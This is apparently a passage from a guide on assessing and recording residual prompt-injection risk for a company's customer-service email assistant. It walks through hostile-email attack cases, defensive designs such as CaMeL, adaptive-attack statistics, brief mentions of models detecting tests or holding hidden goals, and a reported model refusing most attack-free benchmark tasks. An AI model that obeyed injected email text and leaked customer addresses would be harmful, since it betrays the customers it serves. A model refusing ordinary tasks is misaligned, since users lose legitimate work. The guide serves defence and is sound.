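The spending cap is a deterministic control: a safeguard in ordinary code that gives the same result for the same request, whatever the model outputs. An engineer can read the code and see what it will do. The limit on the order lookup is also deterministic, but it only restricts what a misled assistant can fetch. No control in the table stops a stranger from misleading the assistant, and preventing that may be impossible.

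### Why SQL injection has a repair and prompt injection may not

Security engineers have solved a similar problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Early websites often built these commands by pasting in visitors' text, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into the surname box could change the command and perhaps read the whole database. Parameterised queries fully prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the surname, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname.

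In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that prompt injection has no equivalent repair:

1. A parameterised query works because a database handles instructions and data differently.
2. A language model makes no such distinction. The company's instructions and the stranger's email form one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.
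3. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which text is data. Both methods lay a distinction over a technology that doesn't have one, so they make attacks harder without ruling them out.
4. A model with tools is therefore an unusual kind of confused deputy. Engineers can fix an ordinary one, but a language model is "inherently confusable".
5. An organisation should aim to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. If it can't tolerate the risk that remains, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

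The argument explains why nobody can offer a guarantee, but it can't be used to estimate how often models fail. A future model might resist injection so well that other faults matter more. Even then, the company could learn this only from tests, whereas it can check a parameterised query by reading the code. David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection.

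SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first public descriptions, and developers adopted better defaults only after years of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as organisations build language models into most of their applications.

Some proposed uses fail the test in step 5. A charity that houses people fleeing violent partners might want an assistant like the company's for its public mailbox. Disclosing one address could get a resident killed, so the charity should not let a model that reads strangers' email look up residents. It could still use a model to sort the email into queues, as long as the model has no access to residents' addresses.

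### Training and filtering lower the odds

A supplier can train its model to give the operator's instructions priority. The company can wrap each email in tags that mark it as data, or run a detector over it first. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a detector makes attacks harder, because an attacker must deceive both the detector and the main model, but it classes detectors as heuristic, with no guarantee of stopping every attack. Blocking known phrases is particularly weak, because an attacker can always reword.

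These controls help most against attackers who give up after one attempt. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who helped popularise the term "prompt injection", argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because attackers will look for the other 1%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attack in response, have defeated many published defences.

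Training and filtering also don't reduce the harm a successful attack can do. If the assistant can look up every order, an email that gets past the filter can expose as much as it could have without one. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, David Brauchler of NCC Group (2025) calls guardrails (filters and similar checks around a model) statistical measures and recommends them only as an extra layer of defence.

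### Limits on privileges shrink the harm

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For the mailbox, that means limiting the lookup to the sender's own orders.

The harness has to enforce the rule because a model misled by a stranger can't be relied on to follow it. Brauchler recommends that the code behind the model attach the user's authorisation to every tool call and keep it out of the model's context. The assistant can then request any order, but the lookup runs with the user's permissions and fails if the order belongs to someone else.

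Failed requests are also useful warnings of an attack. An attacker usually needs several attempts to succeed, and David C suggests that organisations watch for failed tool calls to catch attacks early. With the lookup limit in place, a run of refused lookups from one sender deserves a person's attention.

The limit still allows any action the sender is permitted to take, and it does not stop the assistant from writing something false. It also does not protect against forged senders, and honest customers with unusual requests, such as the one asking about a present, still have to wait for staff.

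### Designs that separate trusted from untrusted text

Some tasks need both strangers' text and powerful tools. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply it to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
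|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for their own document |
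| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model can pass on the results but not read them | Tamper with the results |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tamper with the data the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

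Several of these designs assume that a trusted user gives the instructions and that strangers supply only data. The mailbox assistant has no trusted user, and it takes its instructions from strangers' emails. If it committed to a plan after reading a hostile email, it would be following the attacker's plan.

For customer-service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. The mailbox's model could sort each email into one of a dozen types of request. Code would then run the matching lookup for the authenticated sender and fill in a standard reply, so a hostile email could do little more than trigger the wrong standard reply to its own sender. But every request outside the dozen types would go to staff, and a customer with a complicated problem would get a reply that reads like a form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such losses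 case by case but don't measure them.

### CaMeL and its cost in usefulness

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a working code-then-execute system. It suits an assistant with a trusted user, such as an employee. In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A privileged model receives the request, but not the email, and writes a short program.
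2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model with no tools extracts an address from the email.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its untrusted origin and keeps track of the tag as the program uses the address.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the address isn't a trusted one, it can ask the user for approval.

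An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email, but it might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The CaMeL paper identifies this weakness in the plain dual LLM design and adds the tags and policies to address it. Somebody has to write and maintain those policies, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

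In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks divided among several cooperating agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still worked all exploited the handover between agents, where text that one agent had treated as data reached the next as an instruction. A stricter version that keeps instructions and data apart during the handover stopped every attack in the benchmark.

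The agents also completed fewer tasks under this protection when nobody was attacking them. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss under ordinary CaMeL as substantial, and the further loss under the stricter version as generally smaller. The overall loss was much smaller for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the test, than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for Fable 5 need some care, since it refused 52 of 97 attack-free tasks, possibly because the benchmark as a whole resembled an attack.

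Most of the failures came from committing to a program before seeing any data. Suppose an order record contains the text "see courier's note". An ordinary agent can open the note, but an agent under CaMeL can open it only if the program includes that step. Better models write programs that anticipate more such steps, which may explain why they lose less performance under CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so their test left out the work of maintaining policies and answering approval requests. A company that needs those policies will probably lose more time than the benchmark indicates.

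A home-made version of a published control may not protect as well as the original. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes a simplified control that keeps CaMeL's core principle for agents that run commands on a computer. It barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The benchmark's adaptation of Progent, a control that limits an agent's privileges, cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with usefulness measurements. These results apply only to the benchmark's adaptations and are little evidence about the original systems. But a company that builds from a published design is also making an adaptation, so it has to test its own version.

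### Can architecture fully mitigate prompt injection?

Brauchler and David C appear to contradict each other. In the abstract of his Black Hat talk, Brauchler promises architectural patterns and validation strategies that "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks". David C warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection.

Much of the contradiction disappears because David C is describing the model, which a stranger may always be able to mislead, while Brauchler is describing what an attacker can achieve by misleading it. Brauchler accepts David C's point. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, he writes that no secure mechanism lets a designer expose a model to untrusted data and also trust its output, so he tells designers to stop trying to prevent injection and make it "unimpactful". In his example, one model takes a shopper's requests and can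 make purchases, while another model with no sensitive tools summarises product reviews. A hostile review can make the summary wrong, but it can't trigger a purchase. Brauchler's claim of complete mitigation concerns consequences like an unwanted purchase, and David C's advice to put deterministic safeguards around the model is aimed at the same consequences.

They still differ over how much the remaining risk matters. An incorrect summary of raincoat reviews is a nuisance, but incorrect text from the mailbox assistant can directly harm customers, for example by giving them a false refund hotline or telling them that a recalled heater is safe. Taking away the assistant's tools doesn't prevent this, because its job is to write to customers. Brauchler also concedes that his main designs have a single point of failure. If an attacker's text reaches the privileged model, the system is no safer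 than one that gives a single model every tool.

"Fully mitigated" can therefore be true of a particular harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, for as long as the separation holds, but not of prompt injection as a whole. A risk owner who hears the phrase should ask which harm the speaker means and which parts of the design have to keep working. They should also ask about the evidence, since Brauchler draws on NCC Group's work with dozens of applications but gives no failure rates.

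In practice, David C and Brauchler would often give the same advice. David C's argument leads to rejecting the use of a model for the charity's mailbox, and Brauchler would remove the address lookup from the model that reads strangers' email, so either way the charity would have no automatic lookup.

### Human approval needs its own evidence

The company could have a clerk approve every reply before it goes out, but this works only if the clerk notices bad replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant one might miss information hidden in an outgoing draft. Willison fears that people who face constant approval requests will start saying yes to everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged. All of this is argument and anecdote, with no figure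 for how often reviewers miss bad actions.

Reviewers also need to see what they are really approving, with enough information to check it. One of Brauchler's slides shows a user approving a friend request while the system transfers funds. To prevent this, ordinary code should generate the approval screen from the action the system is about to carry out, including the real recipient and amount, rather than from the model's description of it. At the mail-order company, a clerk who sees only a draft reply can't tell whether the address in it belongs to the sender, so the screen should show the sender's address beside it.

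The company can measure how well approval works by adding drafts it knows are bad to the clerks' normal queue and counting how many they stop. If the clerks stop 19 out of 20 on a quiet morning but only 12 out of 20 late in the afternoon, the company should plan on the afternoon figure. The planted drafts should be rare, because clerks who expect one in ten drafts to be planted will probably look harder than clerks who haven't seen a planted draft for a month.

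If clerks spend 30 seconds checking each reply, 600 replies a day take five hours, which may be most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The company could send clerks only the replies that contain an address or mention product safety. It would then rely on the code that selects those replies, and would have to test that code too.

### Indemnities and insurance

The company may also try to get someone else to pay for harm that its controls don't prevent. A supplier can offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims against its customer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that contracts for generative AI already include indemnities. Their scope matters because an indemnity for copyright claims, for example, would pay nothing for a leaked address.

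Insurance has become harder to rely on. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover AI-related losses because they did not exclude them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

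That wording could leave the company without cover if a customer's house burns down after the assistant says a recalled heater is safe. The insurer might argue that the fire arose out of the assistant's answer, while the company might argue that it arose out of a faulty heater. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over what the exclusions include. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

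It isn't clear how many policies now contain such exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have submitted, but insurers don't have to use an approved form. One of the people who wrote the ISO exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The same article describes a broader "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for professional and directors' liability. Other insurers, including CFC, are adding explicit AI cover to some policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

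Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They worked mostly from public material, so their results show what insurers say they cover, which may not match what they would pay. They conclude that the risk "calls for controls before coverage" when a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, as the mailbox did as first proposed. Insurers also struggle to price a failure in one widely used model, because it could produce claims from many customers at once.

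A cyber policy might not cover the address leak. Such a policy may cover unauthorised access to a computer system, but Leung and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether prompt injection counts. The stranger in the company's tests only sent an email to a public address, and the assistant used access that the company had given it. The company should describe both the leak and the fire to its insurer and get a written answer before relying on insurance for either.

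## Measuring the remaining risk of a probabilistic system

So far the mail-order company has described its remaining risk only in words, such as "products the code fails to recognise". The risk owner can't compare a phrase like that with a tolerance of one leaked address a year. To get a figure, the company has to estimate how often the system fails, how often a failure gets past the controls and hurts someone, and how much that costs.

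### From failures to losses

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the expected loss from one kind of failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity of the harm

Expected loss is the average loss over many uses of the system. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so any error comes from the numbers that people put into it. All three numbers must refer to the same system configuration and the same unit, such as one email.

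For the recalled heater, the unit is one question about a recalled product, the failure is a reply that the product is safe, and the harm is a house fire. Suppose the assistant gives this wrong reply 2% of the time, and the code that adds recall notices misses 5% of the wrong replies. Of the customers who get a wrong reply without a notice, one in 500 has a fire, at an average cost of $500,000. If everyone who sees a notice stops using the heater, the probability of harm given a failure is 5% × 1/500, or 0.01%. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.0001 × $500,000 = $1 per question, or $400 a year if customers ask 400 such questions a year.

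Each factor needs its own evidence. To estimate the failure rate, the company should test the system on questions like those its customers ask, in roughly the same proportions. The second factor needs tests that start from a failure, because four hundred ordinary questions would produce only about eight wrong replies, too few to judge the code that adds notices. The developers can instead write several hundred false reassurances, feed them to the code and count how many it passes without a notice. The company has to get the chance of a fire from the manufacturer or a safety regulator.

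Severity estimates come from insurance claims, legal advice and the mail-order company's own records. An industry average is a poor substitute because the cost of a breach at this company depends on how many addresses the lookup can return. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites one such average, an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection.

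A small test can make a control look more effective than the evidence supports. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures (30%) cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it, so the control seems to prevent 96% of the harm. A cautious comparison divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. That gives 0.41, so the tests support a reduction of only 59%.

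Attacks need a different first term:

expected loss from misuse = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt and the controls) × expected severity

The company can't estimate P(attempt) from its tests, and Srivastava expects this probability to change in response to the system and its controls. If the company keeps this term separate, it can show the risk owner the expected loss at ten, a hundred and a thousand hostile emails a year without rerunning the tests.

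Srivastava also counts harm from a system that works as its designers intended. If the mailbox reaches its daily spending cap, for example, the assistant stops, and a customer who has just asked about a smoking heater gets no answer. No failure rate covers this case, so the company has to look for it separately.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company limits the order lookup, sends the assistant a fresh batch of hostile emails, and gets no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through a short test. The test can only rule out high rates, and a short calculation shows how high:

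1. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p.
2. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The higher p is, the smaller that chance. At a confidence level c, the company rules out every p that would produce a clean test with a probability below 1 − c.
4. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, which gives p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

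This is the upper confidence bound, which is close to 3/n at 95% confidence. The table shows how many trials are needed to bring the bound below three common limits with zero or one failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% describes the method. If the company used the method on many systems, at most 5% of the bounds would be below the true rate. The 95% does not mean that this system's true rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound.

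A similar calculation applies to tests with several failures. The original three leaks in 200 emails give an observed rate of 1.5%, but the upper bound is about 3.8%. At 3.8%, the company would expect to use up its yearly tolerance after 26 hostile emails, rather than the 67 implied by the observed rate.

These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often violate independence without noticing. Suppose staff write 30 hostile emails, send each one ten times, and see no leaks. If the wording alone determines whether an attack works, the repeats add no information. The test then has only 30 independent trials, which bound the leak rate at 9.5%, whereas 300 independent trials would bound it at 1%.

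The largest losses can come from failures that testers have never observed. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) tested an image classifier that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. The classifier passed as sound 7 of 45 porous welds, 2 of 64 cracked welds, and none of the 60 welds with "lack of penetration", where the weld metal doesn't reach deep enough into the joint. Under the paper's assumed costs, missing a lack of penetration costs £97,500 on average, missing a crack costs half as much, and missing porosity costs a tenth as much.

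At the observed miss rates, porosity and cracking each cost about £1,520 per defective weld, even though the classifier misses porosity five times as often. The classifier missed no lack of penetration in 60 trials, so the observed cost of that defect is zero. But 60 trials only bound the miss rate at 4.9%, so the expected loss could be as high as £4,700 per weld with this defect, compared with £350 for a human inspection.

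### Fix the threshold before the test

The company should decide what failure rate it will allow before anyone runs the test, because once it has seen the results, it can always find a reason to accept the rate it got. If it expects about 100 hostile emails a year and tolerates one leak, the threshold is 1%, and it needs 299 trials without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that.

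Retesting can make a system look safer than it is. The mailbox's developers reword the assistant's instructions after each failure and test again. Suppose the true leak rate is exactly 1% and the rewording makes no difference. The assistant then has about a 5% chance of handling 299 emails without a leak. If the developers run ten such tests and report the best, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. They needn't be dishonest to do this, since each new wording feels like a new system. To avoid the problem, the company can let the developers practise on one set of emails and keep a second set, which they haven't seen, for a single final test.

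Srivastava treats a claim about a failure rate as supported only if the upper bound is at or below a threshold the organisation fixed beforehand. If the bound is higher, the claim remains unresolved, even if the observed rate is below the threshold. One leak in 299 emails gives an observed rate of 0.33% but an upper bound of about 1.6%. If that bound is above the threshold, the company would have to run a larger test or improve the controls.

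In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests with much higher stakes. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher test score would have changed it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

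Attempts are seldom independent, however. Imagine 1,000 attack texts, of which five always work against the assistant and 995 never do. A tester who picks texts at random will measure a success rate of 0.5%, just as before. What happens next depends on the attacker:

- Someone who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 0.5% chance of success, because the repeats make no difference.
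- Someone who sends 100 different texts has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five.
- Someone who has read one of the five on a forum succeeds on the first attempt, every time.

The formula can be badly wrong in practice too. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would pass 79% by the eighth attempt, and success would be practically certain by the 200th. The measured rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. Presumably the model resisted nearly every attack in some test scenarios and failed early in others.

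A company should therefore directly measure how often attackers succeed when they can make many attempts, by giving testers a fixed number of tries at each scenario. If it has only a single-attempt rate, it can use the formula as a rough warning, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

### Controls that fail together

The same mistake is easy to make with controls. Suppose a filter misses 10% of hostile emails, and a clerk who checks the replies misses 20% of the bad ones. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 2%, which is correct only if the clerk catches attacks that got past the filter as reliably as the rest. Those attacks are probably the best disguised, so the clerk may miss more of them. In the worst case, the clerk misses every one and the combined rate is 10%, since the filter stops the other 90%.

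Srivastava uses this range, worked out by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, whenever nobody has shown that two controls fail independently. For a thousand hostile emails a year, the top of the range is 100 successful attacks, compared with 20 from multiplying the rates. The company can narrow the range by testing the clerk only on replies to emails that got past the filter. If the clerk misses 60% of those, the combined failure rate is 6%.

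Controls that share a weak component often fail together. For example, the mailbox's lookup limit and address check both fail when someone forges the From line. Two filters built on the same language model may also miss the same emails.

A control can also change which part of the system an attacker faces. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 switch some requests to a fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on that fallback model. An estimate made by testing Fable 5.1 alone and multiplying the result by the safeguards' miss rate would have left out all of those attacks. The only safe test is of the whole system with all of its controls switched on.

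### Attackers who adapt

These bounds apply to attacks sampled at random from a fixed collection. An adaptive attacker instead drops attacks that fail and develops those that come close, so the relevant success rate is that of the best attack they can find.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early demonstration that testing only known attacks can understate risk. Agent hijacking is the institute's name for indirect prompt injection. The strongest existing attack in its tests succeeded 11% of the time. After testers developed new attacks against the same agent, the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time. More trials of the old attacks would not have revealed this higher risk. With 110 successes in 1,000 trials, for example, the upper bound on the success rate would have been below 13%, but it would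 have applied only to attacks that a capable opponent would no longer use.

The model in that experiment is now old, but new attacks still succeed against models that passed earlier tests. PromptArmor, a security company, built the *FrontierBreach* benchmark to test models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company says this is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but a risk owner who had relied on the other benchmarks would have concluded that no attack works against this model.

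A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests of whether the model acts as its developers intend, cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the findings on whether the model recognises evaluations.

A bound therefore holds only for the effort that went into the test. Next to the bound, the company should state how many people attacked the system, for how long, with how many attempts, and what they knew about its controls. If two experienced testers with full knowledge of the mailbox spend ten days attacking the system and fail, that is useful evidence, but the company shouldn't turn it into a failure rate by counting the emails they sent.

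### What developers report for current models

Developers now publish attack success rates for prompt injection, and the conditions vary so much that the headline numbers are hard to compare.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% for indirect injection. The table converts these scores into the share of attacks that got through.

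| Model | Setting and conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
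| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6% with no change to the model. Its safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts in the graphical interface. For GPT-6 Sol, the indirect figure would be the right one to use for the mailbox's worst leak, rather than the direct figure, because Cross considers it the one that matters for agents that process untrusted material. At 2.87% per attempt, 24 independent attempts would give an even chance of success.

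A risk owner also needs to know what a percentage measures. If 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The model would be far safer if 0.41% were the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within 200 attempts.

Some published results can't be used in a loss calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. That comparison helps a buyer choose between the two models, but it doesn't provide the attack success rate that a loss calculation needs. Anthropic also ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results may overstate the risk to a customer whose service includes those safeguards.

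The newest rates in the table date from October, and both companies have released stronger models since. Anthropic announced one on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. The older rates can't be assumed to apply to these models, because rates can change a lot from one model to the next. The rate fell fivefold from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and a later model could also do worse.

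None of these settings is a customer-service mailbox either, so the company can use the figures to pick a model but still needs to run its own tests.

### The average loss and the worst plausible loss

The heater's expected loss was $400 a year. A risk owner who saw only that number would accept the risk at once, without learning that it came from a very small chance of burning down someone's house. Two risks can have the same expected loss and need different decisions. A thousand unauthorised refunds of $20 each year cost $20,000, which is also the average yearly loss from a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million. The company could pay for the refunds out of its normal budget, but losing $2 million might bankrupt it.

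Srivastava therefore asks for a second figure, the stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. The company has to list the scenario's assumptions but doesn't need to give it a probability. For the address leak, the scenario might be that an attacker gets around the lookup limit on a Friday evening and copies every address by Monday. The loss can then be estimated and used to judge whether the company would survive.

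Financial firms use a third kind of figure, a tail measure. Expected shortfall at 99%, for example, is roughly the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Calculating it requires a credible distribution of losses, which a new AI system rarely has. In that case, Srivastava advises reporting stress scenarios rather than inventing a tail figure.

Stress scenarios matter more when one model handles every case, because its mistakes can come all at once. Suppose again that the assistant wrongly reassures 2% of the 400 customers who ask about recalled products, or eight a year on average. If the mistakes are independent, the company will almost never have a year with more than 20. But suppose they all come from a faulty product file, which in one year out of 50 leaves out every recall. The assistant then misinforms all 400 customers in that year and none in the other 49. The average is still eight,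 so the expected loss doesn't change, but the worst year is twenty times as bad.

### Do numbers mislead?

Some people would rather not put numbers on such risks. Every figure depends on assumptions about independence, how realistic the tests are and the number of attacks, and a reader who sees "0.4%" may forget them. Di Francesco and colleagues cite the Bank of England's review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that mathematical sophistication had provided "false assurance". The banks' models had not accounted for rare, extreme losses or for risks that depended on one another. A company would make the same mistakes if it multiplied its controls' miss rates together as though they were independent and reported only the average loss.

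The alternative is to grade risks in words, as Anthropic does in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report assesses, among other things, whether the company's models might have hidden goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. It rates one severe form of this "very unlikely" and some supporting claims "somewhat unlikely". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides such questions on "vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

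Two people can agree that a leak is "unlikely" when one means once a year and the other once a century. Nobody can say how many leaks would prove the word wrong, so a risk owner can keep using it even after three leaks. A 1% bound on the attack success rate can be tested, and five successes in the first 50 hostile emails would be enough to show that it is wrong.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can sample the risk. The company can send 299 hostile emails this week, so it has no good reason to describe the leak rate only as "low". Anthropic can't draw 299 independent models from a population and count how many have hidden goals, so any percentage it gave would be a guess that looks like a measurement. The number of hostile emails in a year is an intermediate case, because the company can at least show how the result changes across several assumed values.

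Numbers also let us compare a system's risk with that of current practice, which is never zero. Di Francesco and colleagues compared three ways to check welds: a human inspector, the classifier alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector sees only the welds that the classifier flags for the two most serious defects. If every defect were a crack, the hybrid would be the best choice once more than 87.2% of welds were sound. That result depends on assumed costs and on an inspector who never makes a mistake, which they admit is unrealistic. But anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible when the risk is only rated "low".

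As a compromise, Srivastava gives residual risk either as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that the evidence doesn't support one, and never leaves it at zero by default. He also refuses to add everything up into a single score. Nobody has yet tested whether his framework leads to better decisions, but this part of it is easy to adopt. For the mailbox, the company could give a bound for leaks through hostile emails and state that it has no estimate of the risk from thieves who have broken into a customer's real account. If it left out the second statement, the risk owner would probably assume that risk was zero.

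## Writing the residual-risk record

The mail-order company now has to write down its estimates and what it could not estimate. The risk owner needs enough detail to decide whether to run the assistant, and whoever takes over the mailbox next year needs to know what that decision depended on.

### What the record contains

The record starts with a scenario. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn et al., 2025) lists four parts of a complete scenario: the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the expected result. The guide gives "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a risk that nobody can analyse, and an entry that reads only "prompt injection" has the same problem. In the guide's corrected version, a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre, damages critical file servers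 and costs revenue while the business is interrupted.

Many organisations list their risks in a risk register, a table with one line per risk. The template in NIST's guide has columns for the scenario, its category and priority, its likelihood, impact and exposure, the response and its cost, the owner and the status. One line is about right for senior managers, who compare risks from many systems at once. But the template records likelihood and impact as they stand before the response, and has no column for the risk that remains afterwards. NIST says an organisation can add the residual risk and a target for it.

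The reasoning behind each line goes into a linked risk detail record, which holds the full scenario, the assumptions, the people involved in the decision, and the dates of the last and next assessments. NIST refers readers to its companion report, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), for an example.

For a system that contains a model, the detail record also has to identify the configured system, because the test results apply only to that configuration. It should state the evidence and its limits, who could get hurt, and which controls the risk estimate relies on. It also needs an expiry date, the conditions the company must keep meeting, and a list of events that reopen the decision to accept the risk.

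### A usable entry and a bad one

The table shows two entries for the same risk at the mail-order company. The test results, costs and name are invented.

| Field | Usable entry | Bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Mailbox assistant: supplier's October 2026 model, instructions version 14, order lookup, tips file that only staff can edit | AI email assistant |
| Scenario | A stranger's email misleads the model into requesting another customer's order. The lookup fails to refuse, and the reply gives the stranger that customer's address. | Prompt injection |
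| People affected | Everyone whose address is in the order database, including people who have only received presents and never dealt with the company | Customers |
| Controls relied on | The lookup returns only the authenticated sender's orders. The mail server rejects senders it cannot authenticate. | Strong system prompt, guardrails, address check (planned) |
| Evidence | 299 different hostile emails, which the developers had not seen, each sent once: no leaks. The model requested another customer's order six times, and the lookup refused each time. Two testers who knew the controls attacked for ten days and obtained no address. | Passed red-team exercise |
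| Limits of the evidence | All the emails were in English and none had attachments. The 1% bound below covers attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who adapts may do better. Thieves using a customer's real mailbox have a separate entry, with no estimate. | (blank) |
| Remaining likelihood | At most 1% per hostile email, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 hostile emails a year would leak one address on average, and 1,000 would leak ten. The tolerance is one a year. | Low |
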